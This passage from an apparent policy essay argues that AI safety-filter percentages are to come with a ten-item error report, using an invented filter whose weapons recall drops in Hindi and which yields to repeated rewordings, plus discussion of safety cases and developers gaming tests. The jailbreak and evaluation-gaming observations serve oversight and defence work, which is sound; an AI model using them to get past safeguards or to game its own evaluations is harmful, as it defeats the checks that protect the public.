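In an earlier case, the FTC alleged in December 2024 that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its advertised claim that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. It also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it had claimed. If a vendor of redaction software advertised that it protected everyone's names equally, the FTC could ask for its results by group. A vendor that advertised only its overall recall would have made no claim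 about groups to prove.

### The FTC in 2026

The FTC has since changed its approach to AI in some respects. In December 2025 it withdrew its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, after the Trump administration told it to reexamine orders that might burden AI development. The complaint was about how customers could misuse the tool, so withdrawing the order doesn't suggest that companies may now advertise accuracy they can't prove.

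The agency has continued to pursue false claims about AI products. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over a marketing service called "Active Listening". The FTC alleged that the firms had deceived customers about what the AI-powered service offered. Such an allegation is easier to prove than one about percentages, because the question is whether the product does what the seller described at all.

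In the summer of 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, though the statement isn't mainly about accuracy scores. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC warned companies not to "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, because doing so could deceive consumers. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urge the agency to withdraw the proposal. They argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth and that the FTC should focus on protecting consumers.

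Under the proposal, a developer that added a safeguard changing its model's answers to satisfy a state might have to defend the change to the FTC. Its defense would be stronger if it had told users what it changed and measured how the answers differed. A 95% score on the state's test wouldn't refute the charge that the answers misled people.

### Where a bare 95% would pass

The table applies each rule to a company that can truthfully say only that its system scored 95% on the company's own test.

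| Rule | Is the 95% enough? | Earlier failure that the rule would expose |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | No | A listed identifier left in a note |
| HIPAA Expert Determination | No | Records that are easy to link to a named source |
| UK motivated intruder test | No | People whom a search of the web can identify |
| EU draft guidelines | No | One exposed person, or a group with the same diagnosis |
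| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Possibly, with the metric named and no known weakness to declare | Poor results for a group, if the provider must report them |
| EU code of practice | No | Safeguards that give way to repeated attempts |
| California's frontier law | It neither requires nor forbids the figure | False statements about catastrophic risk |
| FDA guidance | No | Small samples and weak subgroups |
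| Ofcom's criteria | No | A method that works only in the laboratory |
| Consumer law | Yes, if the advertisement claims no more than the test showed | A test on the wrong kind of material |

Privacy law is the hardest law to satisfy with an average because it protects each person in the data. A 95% average doesn't show whether someone can identify a particular patient. The law's main weakness is that the organisation usually makes that assessment itself, in a document outsiders don't see, and a regulator may look at it only after something has gone wrong.

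Consumer law has the opposite weakness. It covers any company that advertises, and even a literally true claim can break the law if it misleads buyers. But a careful company can avoid liability by claiming less. If Workado had advertised "98% accurate on academic text in our own test", and had the results to prove it, the FTC would have had a much weaker case. Buyers would have known what the tool was tested on, but still not how often it mistook human writing for AI writing.

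The rules for AI models leave the largest gap. No rule in the table requires a developer that publishes a harmless response rate of 94.67% to report how that rate varies across all its policy areas and languages, how often the automated grader was wrong, or how many ordinary requests its filters block by mistake. Anthropic published some of this information anyway. A competitor could leave all of it out and still comply, as long as its one percentage was true and not misleading.

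## What regulators should require in an error report

Under most current rules, a developer can advertise a 95% refusal rate without saying what the other 5% were. Regulators could close much of that gap by requiring any such percentage to come with an error report, a short document describing which errors a safety filter makes, how often and under what conditions it makes them, whom they affect and how serious they are. Each of the report's ten items guards against a particular wrong conclusion.

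| Item | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Unit of counting | Blocking 95% of requests means stopping 95% of attackers |
| Recall and false alarm rate, at the setting customers get | A filter that catches a lot must be accurate, or a score from a stricter test setting applies to the product |
| Expected misses and false alarms at the real base rate | Most of the people it blocks meant harm |
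| Results by category, language and user group, with the worst stated | Every category is close to the average |
| Severity of the misses | Two filters with the same miss rate do the same harm |
| Success over repeated tries | Someone who keeps trying has a 5% chance |
| The attacker assumed | A result against ordinary users holds against skilled ones |
| How people checked the labels | The gold standard was right |
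| Uncertainty, including a bound when testers found nothing | No failures found means no failures |
| Expiry date and events that require a retest | Last year's score describes today's product |

Requiring all of these items also makes it harder to hide a weakness in one by improving another, since a developer that raised recall by blocking more of everything would have to report the extra false alarms.

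### Where the items come from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) already recommended several of these items. It proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record, called a model card, with every model they release. The card gives the threshold at which the model turns a score into a decision, and the rates of false alarms and misses at that threshold. It breaks the results down by group and combinations of groups, with confidence intervals.

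One of Mitchell and colleagues' sample model cards covered a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. It missed men's smiles more often than women's, but for older men the larger problem was that it detected smiles that weren't there. Another card covered a detector of toxic comments. Its first version did poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did much better, so a card for one version could badly mislead a user of the other. Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

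The item on labels comes mostly from medicine. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist of 19 items and 50 subitems for medical research. Researchers who follow it report how many people labelled the data, what share was labelled by more than one person, how well the labellers agreed and what experience they had. They also explain any thresholds and give the dates of their oldest and newest text.

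When setting rules for reporting uncertainty, a regulator could draw on *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, its score on a fixed test is exact and needs no margin of error. But a buyer wants to know how the filter will handle similar requests outside the test, and that estimate needs a margin of error.

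Their statistical method also separates two reasons for an imperfect score, which matters when someone can try repeatedly. NIST's *New Report* gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one task, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, they more often got the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. A developer who applied this analysis to jailbreaks could tell whether a few requests always get through or many get through occasionally.

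The items on attackers and expiry come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Under its process, a developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then gathers evidence, preferably with outside help, and plans regular reassessments. The institute says some outside developments also call for new tests, such as the discovery of a new way around safeguards. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of AI systems that work in groups, goes further and recommends certifying a system again after any change to its model, prompt, resources or rules.

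No existing standard covers all ten items for a safety filter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has 28 criteria for reporting tests of what a model can do in chemistry and biology. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, draws on the work of ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It explicitly excludes tests of refusals and other safeguards.

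Voluntary standards also have a poor record. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviews eight studies of medical chatbots. Only one cited a reporting guideline for language models, and none published its prompts in full. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders' records contained about a sixth of those settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

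### A report for an invented filter

Suppose a vendor advertises a filter that "blocks 95% of harmful requests". A company wants to use it in a study app for university students in India, who write in English and Hindi. The company expects 10 million requests a month. The model behind the app can explain enough chemistry and biology to help someone make a weapon. The filter and all its numbers are invented.

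| Item | What the vendor reports |
|---|---|
| **Headline figure** | **Blocks 95% of harmful requests (3,800 of 4,000)** |
| Unit of counting | Single requests. In whole conversations, it stopped the harm in 82% (246 of 300) |
| Deployed setting | 95% recall, 0.5% false alarm rate (100 of 20,000 harmless requests from real traffic) |
| Expected counts | 50 misses and 50,000 false alarms a month, if 1 request in 10,000 is harmful |
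| Worst results | 55% recall on weapons requests in Hindi; 6% false alarm rate on health and biology questions |
| Severity | Of 200 misses, 170 minor, 27 serious and 3 critical |
| Repeated tries | 5% of requests get through at first, 22% within 10 rewordings, 41% within 100 |
| Attacker assumed | Someone with no specialist training and 40 hours to spend |
| Label check | Two outside specialists reread 400 of the "harmful" requests and judged 16 harmless |
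| Uncertainty | ± 0.7 points for the headline; 44–65% for weapons requests in Hindi. No universal jailbreak in 240 hours of testing, so attackers might still find one every 80 hours |
| Expiry | After six months, or on any change to the filter or model, or when someone publishes a new bypass |

The vendor adds a table of the requests that the filter blocked:

| | English | Hindi | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
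| Weapons | 272 of 320 (85%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 316 of 400 (79%) |
| Everything else | 2,832 of 2,880 (98%) | 652 of 720 (91%) | 3,484 of 3,600 (97%) |
| All | 3,104 of 3,200 (97%) | 696 of 800 (87%) | 3,800 of 4,000 (95%) |

Weapons requests in Hindi made up only 2% of the test, so the vendor could still have advertised 94% accuracy if the filter had missed all 80 of them.

The full report makes it hard to defend launching the app in both languages, which someone who saw only the headline would probably do. All three critical misses concerned weapons. At 1,000 harmful requests a month, a rate of three in 4,000 would mean about nine critical misses a year, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 26. Weapons requests may well be less common among students than in the test, which would lower the figure.

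The company might therefore launch in English only and send anything related to weapons through a second, stricter filter. Because rewording a request works so often, it would also want to suspend accounts that keep trying. Its biology students would have about one in 17 harmless questions blocked, so it might give them an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. It would then have to test the whole system again, since the vendor's numbers cover only the filter.

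A furniture shop could read the same report and reasonably use the filter unchanged in both languages. If the small model in its customer service chat can't give useful help with weapons, a missed weapons request does little harm.

The vendor should also say how many of the 16 mislabelled requests its filter blocked, because that would narrow the estimate of the filter's true recall. If 4% of the "harmful" requests were harmless, that is about 160 of the 4,000. If the filter correctly let them all through, its true recall is 99%. If it blocked them all, its true recall is slightly below 95%.

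The expected counts are uncertain too, because they depend on an estimated base rate. If reviewers found ten harmful requests in a random 100,000, the true number in 10 million could be between about 480 and 1,840. The filter would then miss between 24 and 92 a month. A regulator should ask for that range and for how the developer calculated it.

### From errors to a decision

An error report doesn't establish whether a filter is good enough, so for the most dangerous uses a regulator could also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

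Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer has to show that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000. Testers at least as capable as these attackers try to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers they get for the hours they spend. When a tester's suspicious requests would have led to a ban, the system notifies the tester but leaves the account open, and the developer adds to the tester's hours the time a real attacker would need to get a new account.

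The developer then compares those hours with the time the assistant would save an attacker. Suppose a weapon would take a novice 1,000 hours without AI and 300 with an unfiltered model. If the novice needs 80 hours to get around the filter, the total is 380 hours, and the model still saves 620. The invented vendor's testers found no universal jailbreak in 240 hours, but that is compatible with an average of 80 hours per jailbreak, so it would not be enough for a safety case against this attacker.

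Clymer and colleagues also build retesting into the argument. They assume the developer needs a month to fix a weakness, so it must keep testing after release and act before its forecast of the risk one month later crosses the limit. A developer that tested once a year couldn't make that argument.

The calculation relies on experts' guesses about how many people would try to cause harm and how long they would keep trying. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that testers can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous ability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. Regulators could reasonably require an error report from any developer that advertises a safety percentage, and a safety case only where one miss could be catastrophic.

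### What testing before release can't supply

Before release, a developer can only estimate what people will ask, and it can't know which attacks they will invent or what they will do with the answers. Other companies may also adapt the model in ways that weaken its safeguards. To find the problems a developer can't foresee, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes adverse-event reporting, in which a central body collects reports of harmful events after a product is in use.

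Medicine adopted this system in stages. In the 1930s more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. In 1962 it also required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Today manufacturers must report these reactions, and doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. Such reports were still needed even with testing before sale. RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators, identified reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had not detected.

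Aviation shows how to get people to report their own mistakes. People voluntarily report near misses and other safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can suspend a pilot's certificate. Those who report get protection from FAA penalties, and the public can read anonymised reports.

For AI, Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring reports of a narrow set of severe events, mainly from the companies that develop the models, and making all other reports voluntary. A company that reported promptly and honestly would avoid punishment unless it had been wilfully negligent. The mandatory list would start narrow because too many minor reports could make the serious ones hard to find. The study app's operator might have to report a critical miss or a universal jailbreak within days, and a student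 could choose to report a blocked biology question.

Incident reports would also improve the next error report, since they could reveal a category of harm that the test left out or trigger a retest before the six months were up. But they can't replace the test's percentages, because forty reports might come from an excellent filter that had screened a billion requests or from a terrible one that had screened 10,000. Gailmard and colleagues note that regulators need usage figures to tell the difference, and that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting.

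Under-reporting is likely to be worse for misuse than for medicine, because someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon has every reason to keep quiet, unlike a patient with a rash. Incident reports will therefore reveal false alarms and accidents much more reliably than successful attacks. Random checks won't find many attacks either. In the invented app, about one in 199,000 of the requests that the filter allows is harmful, so staff who read a random 10,000 a month would usually find none. To find the harmful requests that the filter missed, the operator would have to run a slower, more thorough filter over past traffic and have people check what it flags.

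### Would the report help attackers?

An attacker who reads that a filter stops only 55% of weapons requests in Hindi knows which language to use. The best answer to this serious risk is to write two versions of the report. The public version would include the filter's overall rates, its false alarms and the fact that it does much worse on some weapons requests. A confidential annex for regulators and qualified buyers would identify the language and include the prompts and methods that got past the filter. The AI Security Institute likewise suggests publishing a justification with redactions. In computer security, researchers commonly give a vendor time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a regulator could set a similar deadline for making the annex's results public.

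Secrecy has limited value for a weakness this broad, since an attacker could find it by trying a few languages in an afternoon. It is more useful for a specific jailbreak that took experts weeks to find.

A confidential annex is useful only if someone independent can check it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led testing of leading models, including their safeguards. Bowen and colleagues want government evaluators to have the models without safeguards as well, under strict security.

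### Could small developers afford it?

Most of the expense of testing is people's time, because software can send tens of thousands of test requests for little money. For the invented filter, the vendor spent 240 hours on attacks. Having two people grade each of the 200 misses would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each, and checking the labels would take another 40 hours at three minutes each. The total is roughly 350 hours, or two months of one person's work. A large company could easily spare that time, but a company of five might not be able to.

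Regulators could require more reporting where a miss can do more harm. The furniture shop's supplier might report only the unit of counting, the two error rates, the worst category and the uncertainty. A company whose model could help with a biological weapon would have to report all ten items however small it was, because a small company can release a dangerous model. Buyers could reuse their supplier's report and test only the false alarm rate on their own traffic. It is less clear how far a developer can cut the cost of a test without making it worthless. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it an open research question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

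### Would developers game it?

A developer that has to report results for its worst category can make them look better by merging a weak category with a strong one, writing easy test requests in Hindi, or training the filter on the test itself. A determined company could still manipulate ten numbers, though this is harder than manipulating one.

The best defense is for an auditor to test the filter on requests the developer has never seen. NIST (2026) has started a program that tests AI models for image analysis this way. Organisations contribute data that nobody else can see, and NIST tests developers' models on it. The program is voluntary, and its first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so a regulator would need a separate program for safety filters.

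An auditor would also have to limit how often a developer can submit new versions. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a filter, each with a true recall of 79% on weapons, and their errors are unrelated. On a test of 400 requests, the best of them would score about 83% by luck alone.

Publishing the developer's score beside the auditor's would reveal large discrepancies. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model and test, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Different settings or chance could account for many of these gaps, so they aren't evidence of cheating. But only one organisation had published a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test in the collection, which leaves nobody able to investigate discrepancies in those cases.

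### What about a single pass mark?

A single accuracy number has advantages. An engineer can quickly see whether version 4 of a filter beats version 3. A fixed minimum also gives companies legal certainty, while a report with ten items leaves more room for legal disputes.

Regulators can keep the 95% figure and attach conditions to it. A developer comparing two versions of a filter should test both with the same requests, settings and grading. A legal minimum could require at least 95% recall in every category and a false alarm rate below 1%, measured on the regulator's own requests and at the setting customers use. The hypothetical filter would meet a 95% overall minimum but fail this one, because it stops only 79% of weapons requests.

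The rule should also specify how many requests to test. If a filter caught 95% of the test requests in a category, the test would need about 140 requests for the standard 95% confidence interval to exclude a true recall below 90%. The invented vendor tested only 80 weapons requests in Hindi.

If regulators set a pass mark, some developers will stop improving their filters once they reach it. Regulators would have to raise the mark as filters improve, and, like Ofcom with age checks, they may not yet have the evidence to choose a figure.

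### Which items have evidence behind them

The case for reporting the unit of counting and the base rate is simple arithmetic, because changing either one changes what a percentage means, whatever the system. Standard statistics also support reporting uncertainty, even when testers find no failures.

The experiments on weak categories, repeated attempts and relabelling support requiring three more items. A regulator would have to choose how many attempts to test, which groups to compare and how many labels to recheck, because the experiments don't determine these.

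Severity depends more on judgment. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each made 100 ratings of the harm in ten reported incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the researchers call only "fair". The sample was small, and clearer definitions might improve agreement. Still, a developer that reports three critical misses should also report how many each grader counted before the graders discussed the cases.

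The choice of attacker and the expiry date are also judgment calls. There is good evidence that stronger attackers get better results and that new methods defeat old safeguards, but there is no evidence that six months is a better interval than three or twelve.

It is also uncertain whether such a report helps readers make better decisions. Gallifant and colleagues developed TRIPOD-LLM through expert consensus, and Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 potential users of their cards, most of whom liked them, but neither approach measures decisions. Before making the report compulsory, a regulator could run a trial that gives some buyers only the headline figures for a set of filters and others the full reports. It could then check which group chose the filters that did better in an independent test.
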